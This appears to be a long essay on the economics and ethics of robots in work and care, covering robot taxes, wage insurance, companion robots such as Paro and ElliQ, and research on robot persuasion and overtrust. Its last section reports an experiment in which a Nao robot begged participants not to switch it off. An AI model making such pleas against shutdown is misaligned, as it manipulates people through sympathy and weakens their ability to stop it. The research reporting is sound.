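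A labor shortage justifies using robots only if the shortage persists at a decent wage. One reasonable test is whether vacancies remain after pay has risen to what similar jobs offer. The justification also covers only the tasks that are short of workers. A shortage of people willing to work nights may justify robots that monitor residents at night, but it does not justify replacing the person who runs the afternoon activities. Subsidies for care robots could be conditional on homes keeping their staffing hours for a few years, which would speed up adoption while protecting workers.

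### Retraining and wage insurance

Some workers will lose their jobs anyway. Retraining programmes can pay for them to learn different work. The best American evidence on retraining comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Benjamin Hyman (2018) compared similar workers whose applications went to stricter or more lenient government investigators. Workers who got help because their investigator was lenient earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than those who did not get help, but by the end of the decade their annual earnings were no higher.

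That fading could be a serious problem with robots, because a welder who retrains as a warehouse worker may find a humanoid robot there five years later. Retraining also takes months, during which people earn little, and this is harder on a 58-year-old than on a 28-year-old.

Wage insurance pays a displaced worker part of the difference between her old wage and a lower new one. The American programme included a version for workers aged 50 and over, which covered half the difference up to a total of $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $48,000 would get $6,000 a year until she reached the limit. Because workers get the money only if they take a new job, they have a reason to accept worse-paid work quickly instead of waiting for a job like the old one.

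Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people who were just old enough to qualify for wage insurance when they lost their jobs with people who were slightly too young. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive calculate that the programme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. This is unusually good evidence for a labour-market policy, but the programme was small. If a whole region lost its factories at once, many insured workers would compete for the same few vacancies, and wage insurance might help employers offer lower wages. The programme stopped taking new workers in 2022.

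### Taxing robots

"Robot tax" can mean at least three things. A government could charge a percentage of a robot's price, like a sales tax. It could withdraw tax breaks that make automation cheaper. Or it could charge the employer something like the income tax that the replaced worker used to pay, as Bill Gates suggested in 2017. Gates's version seems fair, but someone would have to decide how many workers each robot replaced, and some robots, such as a monitoring robot in a Japanese nursing home, may have replaced none.

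Even a tax on the price of robots needs a definition of a robot. The ISO definition covers a self-driving floor scrubber but not the software that answers a company's phones, though both can replace a worker. If the tax covers only machines that meet this definition, employers have a reason to automate with software instead. Widening the tax to all labour-saving equipment would turn it into a tax on investment in general.

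The standard economic argument against taxing robots rests on a 1971 theorem by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. It implies that governments should not tax intermediate goods, which are goods, such as robots, that companies use to make other things. Governments should instead let companies produce as efficiently as possible and redistribute the proceeds through taxes on income and consumption.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, argue that the theorem fails during the transition to automation. In their model, people do either routine work, which robots can take over, or non-routine work. Cheaper robots push down routine wages. The government could compensate routine workers through the income tax alone, but high tax rates discourage people from working. A robot tax makes robots more expensive, which keeps routine wages up and reduces the need to redistribute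 through the income tax. The gain can outweigh the lost efficiency as long as many workers chose routine jobs long ago and cannot switch.

A permanent tax on robots would make routine jobs more attractive to young people, who can still choose their occupation and would do better to train for something else. The best tax therefore shrinks as older workers who are stuck in routine jobs retire. In an article for VoxEU, Guerreiro and his co-authors put it at 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second and 1% in the third, falling to zero once all those workers have retired.

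Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning reach a similarly low figure with a different method. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, they derive formulas that set the tax from measured effects of robots on wages at different income levels, without a full model of the economy. They estimate a tax of between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, as MIT's *Should we tax robots?* reports. They also show that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality keeps rising. The tax depends on how much one more robot would change wages, which can be small when there are already many robots.

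Taxes this low would rarely stop an employer who has a lot to gain. A one-off tax of 3.7% on the $320,000 humanoid in the payback example would be $11,840. A robot that fully replaced three Hyundai workers would save that much in three weeks. If the robot saved only $20,000 a year, the tax would add seven months to an already long payback period and might prevent the purchase. This arguably counts in the tax's favour, because robots that barely save money are the worst for workers in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

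Both results depend on people having other work to move into. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that young people can train for jobs robots won't take. Costinot and Werning base their estimate on the effects of past robots, nearly all of them in factories. If humanoids could do many kinds of routine and non-routine work, neither result would be a reliable guide.

Governments have mostly talked about robot taxes without introducing them. In 2017, South Korea announced a cut of up to two percentage points in the tax credit for companies that invested in equipment to raise productivity. Companies still received a smaller credit after the cut, which newspapers called the world's first robot tax. For a company that lost the full two points, the effect on cost was much like a 2% tax, well within Costinot and Werning's range. The country's priorities have since changed, and the government plans to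 spend nearly €1.5 billion by 2030 on promoting humanoids in industry, construction and logistics, according to БНТ's *В Южна Корея хуманоидните роботи завладяват света на труда*.

The European Parliament also debated the idea in 2017. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, suggested in a draft report that companies might have to disclose how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could use the figures for taxes and social security contributions. She also asked governments to consider a basic income. In February, Parliament adopted a resolution calling for EU rules on robots, but a majority removed the passages on taxes and basic income. The robot industry had argued that a tax would hurt competitiveness and jobs, and a tax in one country, like a veto in one factory, would indeed not apply to competitors elsewhere.

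### Owning the machines

If robots shift income from wages to profits, workers can protect themselves by receiving a share of the profits. The Hyundai union's largest demand was for 30 per cent of the previous year's net profit, which would have been more than 3 trillion won, or about 75 million won per member. The union would have received this share whether people or robots built the cars. It values the whole package it accepted at 40.84 million won per member (about $29,500) for the year.

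The 15 shares in that package show the weakness of owning stock in one's employer. Hyundai's share price more than doubled after it presented Atlas, reaching a record 755,000 won in June. By mid-October it had fallen to 312,000 won, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor steps up physical AI push amid Chinese competition, stock slump* (2026). Fifteen shares were worth 11.3 million won at the peak and 4.7 million in October. A worker whose company fails can lose her job and her savings at the same time. Employee shares also don't help the young people Hyundai will not hire.

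A public fund avoids both problems by holding shares in many companies on behalf of everyone. Alaska has run one since 1976, using money from oil, and pays each resident a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a combination of similar states and found no fall in total employment, though more people worked part-time. The payments are too small to show what people would do with an income they could live on. Starting a fund is also harder without oil, because the government has to raise taxes or borrow to buy the shares.

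### If robots replaced most labour

Most of these measures depend on employers still needing people. The union's strikes were expensive for Hyundai because it could not build cars without union members, but a strike at a factory run by robots would cost the owner very little. Retraining and wage insurance help only if there is another job to go to.

Staffing minimums would still protect jobs, since they legally require employers to employ people even when a robot could do the work. But someone has to pay for staff whom the owner no longer needs. Residents and taxpayers might pay willingly in a nursing home, where many people want human company, but there might be much less willingness to pay in a warehouse.

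A robot tax would lose its original purpose once no one did routine work, because there would be no routine wages left to protect. In an earlier version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2019) considered a tax system that pays everyone an equal lump sum, and found a robot tax worthwhile only while automation is partial. At low rates, the tax would not replace the lost income tax either. If the state had collected a quarter of the pay of three Hyundai workers, it would lose about $51,000 a year when a robot replaced them, while a 3.7% robot tax would raise $11,840 once. Governments would need to tax profits, land or consumption much more heavily to pay for the lump sum.

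Broad ownership of capital is the only measure here that pays more as automation spreads. If a public fund owns a tenth of a country's capital, and capital earns 40% of national income, the fund receives 4% of that income. If robots raise capital's share to 90%, the fund receives 9%. That would still be far too little to replace most people's wages, so the fund would have to own much more than a tenth. Buying that much takes decades of saving, which is easiest to start while most people still have wages to save or tax.

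## Robots as carers and companions

Social substitution occurs when a robot takes the place of human contact that a person would otherwise have had. A care-home resident may see fewer people because a robot now keeps her company, even if the home hasn't cut any jobs. Wage insurance and public funds can make up for lost pay, but not for this loss of contact. The same robot can also bring people more human contact, and most of the research so far cannot show which happened.

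### How a robot adds to human contact or replaces it

A robot can give people something to talk about, as when a carer passes a robot seal around a lounge of residents who rarely speak to each other. It can also help someone practise a social skill, such as reading another person's gaze, that they later use with people. And it can take over some of the staff's work, so they have more time to sit with residents.

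Supporters often claim that robots both make care more efficient and improve the lives of the people receiving it, which the review *Increasing efficiency and well-being* calls the double-benefit argument. A little evidence supports the efficiency claim. *A Systematic Review of Robotic Rehabilitation for Cognitive Training* describes a Spanish study of 30 people with intellectual disabilities, in which caregivers had a significantly lower workload when a robot helped with mental exercises. But the study lasted two days, too short to show what caregivers would do with the time they saved.

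Robots can replace people in equally undramatic ways. A son who knows that a robot chats to his mother all day may feel less guilty about skipping a visit. A manager may count robot sessions as activities and not replace the activities assistant when she leaves. The mother may get used to a companion that is never busy or in a bad mood, and start to find people demanding.

A loneliness questionnaire cannot show whether a robot has increased or reduced a person's contact with other people. Imagine a widow who talks with people for 60 minutes a day and then gets a robot, which she talks to for 20. Her time with people might rise to 65 minutes if she tells her neighbours about the robot, or fall to 45 if her son phones less. Her total conversation goes up either way, to 85 or 65 minutes, and she may well report feeling less lonely after a month in both cases.

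To tell them apart, researchers have to record how much time people spend with staff, family and friends before and after the robot arrives. They need a control group, because people often get a robot when they are loneliest, and many would have felt better later anyway. They should compare the robot with something cheaper, such as a soft toy, and ideally with a human visitor. The study also has to run until the novelty has worn off, and continue after the robot is taken away to see whether the benefits last and the visitors come back. No study described below did all of this.

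### A robot seal and a soft toy

The most rigorous test of Paro, the robot seal, is an Australian study of 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes, *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017). The researchers randomised whole homes instead of individual residents so that nobody in a comparison group would come across the robot by accident. Residents in nine homes got a Paro for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. Residents in ten homes had the same sessions with a Paro whose robotic features had been disabled, making it a soft toy. The other nine homes provided their usual care.

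A research assistant handed the resident the robot seal and then left her to do what she liked with it. In earlier studies someone had usually led the session, so the benefit might have come from that person's company. Moyle and colleagues filmed the residents and measured how long they showed each kind of behaviour. The table gives effect sizes, which express a difference in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 is small and 0.6 is medium.

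| Outcome after ten weeks | Paro compared with the soft toy | Paro compared with usual care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking at the seal | More (0.61) | Not applicable |
| Talking to or about the seal | More (0.29) | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | No significant difference | More (0.20) |
| Agitation, from video | No significant difference | Less (0.12) |
| Agitation, rated by staff | No significant difference | No significant difference |

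The working Paro held residents' attention better than the soft toy, but the toy did about as well for mood and agitation. Some of the robot's advantage was novelty, since it gave residents clearly more pleasure than the toy in the first week but not significantly more by the fifth. Five weeks after the sessions ended, almost no benefit remained. A few residents became angry during sessions, for example when Paro interrupted what they were doing or someone took it away.

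The trial provides less evidence about human contact. Moyle and colleagues recorded whether residents used the seal to engage with other people and found no significant difference between the robot and the toy, but the individual sessions left little opportunity for such contact. They did not track family visits or staff time. They recommend using Paro when staff are busy elsewhere and never as a replacement for staff time. The advice is sensible, though the trial did not compare Paro with a member of staff.

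In *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*, Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues (2013) randomised 40 residents of an Auckland care facility either to sessions with Paro, for an hour twice a week over 12 weeks, or to the facility's normal activities. Loneliness fell significantly in the Paro group compared with the control group. The researchers also observed residents as a group, and more of them joined in conversation about the robot than about the dog that lived there.

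This is good evidence that a robot can get people talking to each other, though it comes from one facility. Part of the effect may again be due to novelty, since residents already knew the dog. Together with the Australian results, this evidence suggests that how staff use the seal matters at least as much as its electronics. But the two trials measured different outcomes, so they cannot show whether this is so.

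### What the trials add up to

A pooled analysis by Kim and Jeon (2026), *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, is less encouraging. It covered 34 randomised trials of robots in care and therapy, with 2,476 participants in 17 countries. Of the seven outcomes analysed, only neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety and delusions, improved significantly, with an effect size of 0.44. That result is fragile because it rests on six trials, and leaving out any one of five of them makes it non-significant.

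Kim and Jeon also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate the range of effects to expect in a new setting. For neuropsychiatric symptoms the interval runs from −0.42 to 1.30, so a home that bought robots might see its residents get somewhat worse or much better. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine use. Their review has at least one mistake, since it gives the same result, to the second decimal place, for the Australian trial and one from Hong Kong. This error concerns a null result and does not strengthen the case for robots.

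The largest effect on these symptoms, 1.05, came from a four-month care-home trial of Joy for All pets, simple robotic animals that cost far less than Paro. This fits the soft-toy result that a cheap object can provide much of the comfort. It is less clear who benefits. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* reports that residents with milder impairment and less agitation gained more from Paro, whereas a Norwegian trial in Kim and Jeon's review found better quality of life only among people with severe dementia.

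The seven outcomes Kim and Jeon pooled do not include loneliness or time spent with other people. Only two of the 34 trials took place in homes or the community, where companies now sell companion robots. Kim and Jeon searched up to the end of April 2026, but the newest trial that met their criteria dates from 2024. The evidence therefore mostly concerns robots with limited, scripted behaviour, whereas robots now on sale increasingly use language models to hold open-ended conversations.

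Studies of robots driven by language models have been small, and several recruited students. In *Can an LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot Effectively and Safely Deliver Cognitive Behavioral Therapy?* (2024), Mina Kian and colleagues randomly assigned 38 university students to do daily therapy exercises with a robot, with a chatbot that used the same language model, or on paper worksheets. After 15 days, psychological distress had fallen significantly in the robot and worksheet groups but not in the chatbot group. In *Co-Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (2026), Zohar, Benhamou and Laban cite another study in which repeated conversations with such a robot improved students' mood and their understanding of their emotions. Students differ greatly from isolated 80-year-olds, so these results are weak evidence about companionship in old age.

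*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), reports a larger trial that did measure contact with people, though it tested a chatbot without a body. In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. At the end, those who used it most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it. Researchers could easily ask participants in robot trials the same questions about socialising.

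### A month of games with autistic children

Unlike Paro, robots for autistic children are usually meant to teach a skill that the child will use with people, so contact with people is the outcome researchers want. One such skill is joint attention, or sharing interest in something with another person, for example by following their gaze.

In *Improving social skills in children with ASD*, Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (2018) put a robot into the homes of 12 autistic children, aged 6 to 12, for a month. Each day the child, a caregiver and the robot spent up to half an hour on a story and games. The robot looked at the child, then at something on the screen, then at the caregiver, to draw the child's gaze towards the adult. It ran without help from the researchers and made the games harder or easier depending on how the child was doing.

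An independent assessor tested the children's joint attention with the robot absent. Their average score was 16.9 a month before the robot arrived and 15.7 on its first day, so they were not already improving. By the last day it had risen to 20.9. Thirty days after the robot left, about half of this gain had been lost, and the average of 18.2 was not significantly above the first-day score.

These averages come from only nine children, and there was no separate control group. The children also got half an hour of a parent's full attention on most days, and the same games without a robot might have worked as well. Caregivers reported that the children made more eye contact with other people, but the caregivers knew about the robot and presumably hoped it would help.

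Human partners seem to do about as well as robots. *Examining joint attention with the use of humanoid robots* reports that 30 autistic children performed equally well with a robot and with a person. In a small training study in the same paper, the robot had to give more prompts than the human did. A robot's advantage would then be that it is available every evening, when a therapist is not. Scassellati and colleagues also kept a caregiver in every session, which makes the robot less likely to replace people than if it had only kept the child occupied.

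### New York's ElliQ programme

ElliQ is a talking robot the size of a small table lamp, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics for older people who live alone. It has no face, but it swivels and lights up, and it starts conversations without waiting for a command. The New York State Office for the Aging began giving ElliQ to isolated older residents in 2022. According to Hoodline (2026), the office has placed about 750 of the roughly 900 robots it acquired, and active users interact with ElliQ about 37 times a day, for a total of 23 minutes. The average interaction therefore lasts about 37 seconds, so many are probably greetings, reminders and short remarks.

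The programme is best known for the claim that ElliQ reduces loneliness by 95%, which the agency and the manufacturer announced together, as Robotics 24/7 reported. Fortune (2023) instead reports that 95% of users said they felt less lonely. If each of them felt only slightly less lonely, average loneliness might fall by only a tenth.

Even the weaker claim has problems. The programme had no control group, and Small (2026), in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’*, notes that the figure covers only people who used ElliQ for at least 30 days. It therefore excludes anyone who disliked the robot and stopped using it sooner. Users also knew that the agency asking about their loneliness had given them the robot for free, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

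Some people clearly like ElliQ. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a man whose robot greets him every morning, asks how he slept and keeps him company through the day. A user in Maryland told AARP, an American organisation for older people, that she had met new people since installing hers. But the programme's published figures do not show whether these cases are typical, or whether the daily 23 minutes replaced silence, television or a call to a friend. The state could have found out cheaply by allocating the robots by lottery and asking people still on the waiting list the same questions as the users.

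### The dispute over robot care and friendship

Some philosophers would object to companion robots even if every trial had gone well. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) that older people need others who care about them, and that robots cannot care about anyone. A resident who feels loved by a robot is mistaken, and the Sparrows think it is wrong to make someone happy through a mistake about something so important. They also predicted that care providers short of money would use robots to cut staff, whatever the designers intended.

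Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has watched residents confide in Paro. In her 2012 talk *Connected, but Alone?*, she described a woman who was talking to the robot seal about the loss of her child. The seal seemed to follow the conversation, and it comforted her. Many onlookers were impressed, but Turkle was upset because the woman was trying to make sense of her life with a machine that has no understanding of life or death. She also objected that the onlookers were glad the robot was listening when one of them could have listened instead.

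John Danaher defends the opposite view in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). He starts from Aristotle's distinction between friendships based on usefulness, on pleasure, and on mutual goodwill and admiration. A robot can fairly easily be useful or pleasant company. Critics usually object that it cannot be the third kind of friend because it has no real concern for anyone. Danaher replies that we cannot directly observe our human friends' concern either. We judge it by how they behave over time, and if a robot behaved like a friend just as consistently, we would have the same grounds for calling it one. He adds that even a lesser friendship with a robot can be worth having alongside human ones.

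The Sparrows' side has a good answer to this. A person's kind behaviour is evidence of concern partly because we know she is built like us, and we know what concern feels like. When a company has designed a robot to seem caring, that design is another explanation for the same behaviour. Danaher's argument is also about robots that might exist one day. A machine that forgets a bereavement because of a software fault does not meet his standard of consistency.

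Danaher is more persuasive on deception. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), he distinguishes a robot that seems to have feelings it lacks from one that conceals something it does, such as recording conversations. He regards only the second as a betrayal. Most adults who stroke Paro know that it is a machine, and enjoying it need involve no more deception than enjoying a film. But the distinction doesn't much help a resident with advanced dementia who believes Paro is alive and worries about feeding it, because she cannot tell that it is a machine.

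In the Australian trial, the soft toy calmed residents about as well as the working robot without moving or making a sound, so a home can offer much of the comfort with less pretence. A resident with dementia may still believe that a soft toy is alive, however. Telling people that a robot is a machine may not prevent attachment. The CNRS Ethics Committee, which advises France's national research centre, says in *The phenomenon of attachment to ‘social’ robots* (2024) that users tend to form a bond even when they know perfectly well that they are dealing with a machine. The committee accepts that such bonds may ease loneliness but worries that people may become dependent on robots and withdraw from others.

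Shannon Vallor's *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011) raises a different objection, about the effect on the carer. She argues that people learn patience and empathy by looking after each other, and that fewer would learn them if robots did most of that work. Even a robot that met all of Danaher's conditions for friendship would leave a daughter with less practice at caring for her father. But Vallor also recognises that exhaustion does not make carers more caring, and that a robot that takes over the most tiring work may let someone carry on who would otherwise have given up. Caregivers in Japanese homes with robots put more of their effort into "human touch" tasks. It is still a conjecture that people lose the ability to care when they do less of it.

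Amanda and Noel Sharkey take a more case-by-case approach in *Granny and the Robots* (2012). They list six worries, including reduced human contact, loss of privacy and the infantilising of older people, but they think some robots could leave people better off. A robot that helps a woman use the toilet on her own reduces her contact with an assistant, and she may be delighted about that. The Sparrows' argument doesn't account well for such cases, because it depends on the assumption that older people nearly always want more human contact.

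The Sharkeys' approach depends on knowing how much human contact people lose when they are given a robot, which hardly any trial has measured. That gap matters more for policy than whether a robot can be a true friend. Even if Danaher is right, robots that give families and managers a reason to stay away will leave many people with less company than they want. The Sparrows' prediction about staff cuts has not come true in the Japanese homes, but those homes were already short of carers.

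### When the company closes

A companion robot can also stop working because its maker runs out of money. Moxie was a small talking robot for children, made by the Californian company Embodied and sold for about $800. It taught social and emotional skills, which is why some parents of autistic children bought it. Its conversations depended on language models running on remote servers. In December 2024, Embodied told customers that a funding round had failed, that it was closing, and that the robots would soon stop working. It could not offer most customers a refund.

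Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children, and some families posted videos of children crying at the news. The company then released software that let owners run Moxie from a computer at home. This was a decent thing to do, but many parents could not have managed the setup. Owners had to install an update while the old servers were still running, then set up and pay for their own access to a language model.

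This had already happened to Jibo, the robot in Scassellati's study. By the time the study came out, Jibo's maker had failed and Gizmodo was calling the robot outdated. In 2019, the robots told their owners that their servers would soon be turned off.

When a companion robot stops working because its provider has closed, the harm depends on how much human contact the robot had replaced. A resident who talks to the robot between visits loses a pastime. If visits had become less frequent because she had the robot, she loses most of her company at once, and her relatives may not know it has happened.

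### Safeguards against substitution

One safeguard is to design robots that users eventually stop needing. Zohar and colleagues asked five autistic adults what they would want from a robot that trains social skills. One said it "should teach us to live without it", and another compared it to training wheels on a bicycle. They wanted a lot of help at first and less as they improved. They also wanted the robot to disagree with them sometimes, because a partner who always agrees is poor preparation for dealing with real people.

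A 90-minute session with five men can suggest a design but is too little to show that it works. The obvious test is to remove the robot and measure the skill again, as Scassellati and colleagues did. Their result suggests that a month with the robot followed by a sudden stop is not enough to preserve the gain. A longer programme with gradually shorter sessions might preserve more of it, or might only prolong reliance on the robot.

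This approach suits people who are learning something. It makes little sense for a woman with advanced dementia, who will not outgrow her need for comfort. For lonely people, who fall between these two cases, a robot could try to put them in touch with neighbours and clubs, and its supplier could count reduced use as a success. But a supplier that charges by the month loses income whenever a customer stops needing the robot. Public buyers could pay for increases in human contact instead of for use, if they measured that contact independently of the supplier.

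A human-contact minimum would protect people who will keep their robot indefinitely. Each care plan would guarantee a minimum amount of time with a person, and time with a robot would not count towards it. The staffing minimums in the previous section only ensure that carers are in the building. Minimum times with carers do have a precedent in England, where the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends that home-care visits usually last at least half an hour.

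A home could keep this guarantee and still save staff time. In the earlier example of a home with 30 residents and six assistants, a robot that does a third of the work frees 16 hours of staff time over an eight-hour shift. Giving every resident 20 minutes of unhurried company would take 10 of those hours. The home would still save six hours, before counting the price of the robot.

A minimum like this is easy to fake. Busy staff may record conversations that never happened, or count the minutes they spend washing someone in silence. Inspectors could ask residents and families, and compare the records with the staff rota. Residents should also be able to refuse, since it is unkind to force conversation on someone who wants to read. Shared activities could count too, and a carer-led group session with Paro would be a good use of the time.

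A rule that sets a minimum of human contact can bind staff, but family and friends can still stop visiting. Care homes could detect this by comparing each resident's visits in the three months before a robot arrives with those in later months, using the visitors' book that many already keep. Visits also fall for other reasons, such as a relative's illness, so one resident's record proves little. A company that runs many homes could introduce robots in a randomly chosen half of them first, then compare visits there with visits in the homes still without robots.

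Monitoring is harder in private homes. A robot's cameras could record who visits and how long they stay, but its supplier would then hold a record of a lonely person's social life. A monthly phone call from someone independent would be less precise but much less intrusive. The CNRS Ethics Committee has called for an observatory to collect long-term data on how people use social robots and how this affects them. Those data should include a count of visits and calls. If a mother received fewer visits, someone could phone her daughter or offer the mother a volunteer visitor, but the decline would not justify ordering the daughter to visit.

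Continuity plans cover what happens if a robot's maker fails. A buyer can require several months' notice before servers close, a basic mode that works without the internet, and a copy of the software held by a third party who releases it if the company fails. Paro needs little of this because it runs on its own electronics. A robot that depends on a large language model needs more than a copy of its software, since someone has to pay for the servers and fix security faults in a machine with a microphone in someone's bedroom. The supplier could set money aside for this, though that would raise the price and a small company might not be able to afford it.

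An agency that buys hundreds of robots at once, as New York did, can insist on such terms much more easily than a parent who buys one. It can also plan how to support users when a robot stops working. A child needs time to say goodbye and an adult who can explain what is happening. If an older person talks to a robot every evening, the care plan should name someone who will call or visit on the first evening it doesn't work.

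## How a robot influences the people around it, and how to limit that

A robot that regularly keeps someone company can change what they buy, believe and do. Much of that influence is welcome, as when a robot helps an autistic child practise eye contact. But a supplier could use the same abilities to exert undue influence by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement.

### How the influence builds up

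People tend to respond to something that moves and speaks in the same room as if it were alive. Anthropomorphism, which means attributing human feelings, intentions or understanding to a machine, takes very little to trigger. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people attributed emotions to moving geometric shapes and even a moving stick. A robot that turns its face towards whoever is speaking gives a much stronger impression of attention, although its software may only be tracking the position of a face.

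People who feel that a robot is listening may trust it more, grow attached to it and confide in it. Its cameras and microphones also record things they never chose to tell it. Personalisation software can use this record to choose what the robot says to them and when. The company that operates the robot sets the software's goal, which could be to get them to walk more or to increase the company's sales.

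Researchers have often tested how people respond to a robot's presence and behaviour, though mostly in short sessions. There is much less direct evidence on how companies use data from home robots, so that part of the argument relies on evidence about chatbots and apps, and on companies' commercial incentives.

### Whether a robot in the room is more persuasive

Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues at Yale University had people move books around an office at the direction of a humanoid robot. Some participants saw the robot in person, while others saw it over live video. Both groups greeted it and followed its ordinary requests. When it made the odd request to put books in a rubbish bin, those who saw it in person were more likely to comply. They also kept a greater distance from it, much as they might with a stranger.

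Bainbridge and colleagues gave a third group extra information about the robot's gestures in three dimensions, to check whether people on the video link had complied less because they misunderstood where it was pointing. This group still complied less than the people in the room with the robot.

*The benefit of being physically present*, Jamy Li's 2015 survey of 33 experiments, supports the result. Robots were more persuasive in the room than on a screen, and people viewed them more positively. A real robot shown on a screen had no advantage over an animated character, which suggests that being in the room matters more than having a physical body. Li compared the direction of the effects rather than their size, so the survey doesn't show how much more persuasive a robot is in person.

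Evidence on whether people trust robots more than other devices is mixed. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people trusted a robot no more than its on-screen version or a smart speaker, and others in which patients trusted robots more than tablets. In one study, trust in the robot grew over several sessions, which a single laboratory visit would miss. In another, people were more willing to keep using a robot than a speaker after it had made mistakes. If that holds at home, the most important effect of a robot's body may be that people keep using the machine after it fails them.

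### Following a faulty robot in a fire

Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its reliability warrants. In the best-known experiment on it, Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a conference room. With some of them, it first went into the wrong room and circled it twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked one they had come in by.

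All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including those who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller tests, where some followed the robot even when it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. A hidden researcher controlled the robot throughout.

The participants may have had sensible reasons to follow the robot. The route they knew was full of smoke, and they probably assumed that the university would not put them in real danger. Several also said that the sign made the robot seem legitimate.

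Later experiments found much less obedience. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports a test by the laboratory of Wagner, who had also worked on the original experiment. People took part remotely in a simulated building, and this time some participants saw a crowd running away from the exit the robot recommended. The table gives the shares who followed a robot that led them all the way and a series of stationary robots that pointed.

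| What the participant had seen | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots that pointed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

*Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) also found that most people follow the crowd. But people taking part at a computer don't fear being burned. Wagner says that physical experiments meant to check his laboratory's simulations have had mixed results. People can clearly trust a robot too much in a fire, but how often they would is very uncertain from these experiments. People who live alone may be at greater risk than the simulations suggest, since they would have no crowd to follow.

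The Georgia Tech researchers suspect that people treated the robot as an authority figure. An experiment at the University of Toronto seems to contradict them. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that 32 people were more likely to trust help from the robot Pepper when the researchers presented it as an assistant to a human authority than as the authority itself. Both findings could be right if people obey a robot mainly when they have little time to think and the robot seems to have a relevant job.

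People may also obey a robot they do not trust. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, point out that researchers often use compliance as a measure of trust. Serena Booth's experiment at a locked Harvard dormitory gives a good reason to separate the two. Her robot asked passers-by to let it in. Only three of 16 people on their own let it in, but 16 of 21 did when it posed as a food-delivery robot. According to Robohub, those who felt threatened by the robot were just as likely to help it, and one woman let it in because she wanted a video for Snapchat. Their reasons made no difference to the building's security. Only one person stopped to consider whether the robot had permission to enter.

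### Peer pressure and a plea not to be switched off

In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues tested whether robots can exert peer pressure. They adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people judge which of several lines matches another in length after hearing the rest of the group give the same wrong answer. Vollmer and colleagues used three small humanoid robots as the group. Adults gave in to a group of people but not to the robots. The 43 children, aged seven to nine, got 87% of the answers right alone but only 75% with the robots. Of their wrong answers, 74% matched the robots' answer.

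Adults in Vollmer's study may have resisted the robots' influence because they could see the right answer. In *Humans Conform to Robots* (2018), Nicole Salomons and colleagues used a game with no objectively correct answers. Their 30 adult participants changed their answer to match a group of three robots 29% of the time when they could see the robots' choice, compared with 6% when they could not. Many stopped conforming after the robots got something wrong. Choosing between two unfamiliar blood-pressure monitors is more like this game than like comparing lines, so Vollmer's study is weak evidence that adults would resist a robot that recommends products.

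A robot can also appeal to people's sympathy. In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao. Participants planned a week and played a question-and-answer game with Nao, while a hidden experimenter controlled it. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch Nao off if they liked. Nao begged about half of them not to and said it was scared.

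Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Some of those who left it on felt sorry for Nao or did not want to act against its will, but others were curious about what it would do next or worried about pressing the wrong thing. Those who switched it off despite the plea hesitated for 10 seconds on average, about twice as long as people who had heard no plea. Such a delay could cause harm if a robot were pressing on someone's arm.

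With only 43 people in this single study, the true share who would leave a pleading robot on could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 45%. Even so, 30 of them ignored the plea, so most people can resist this kind of pressure for at least a few seconds.

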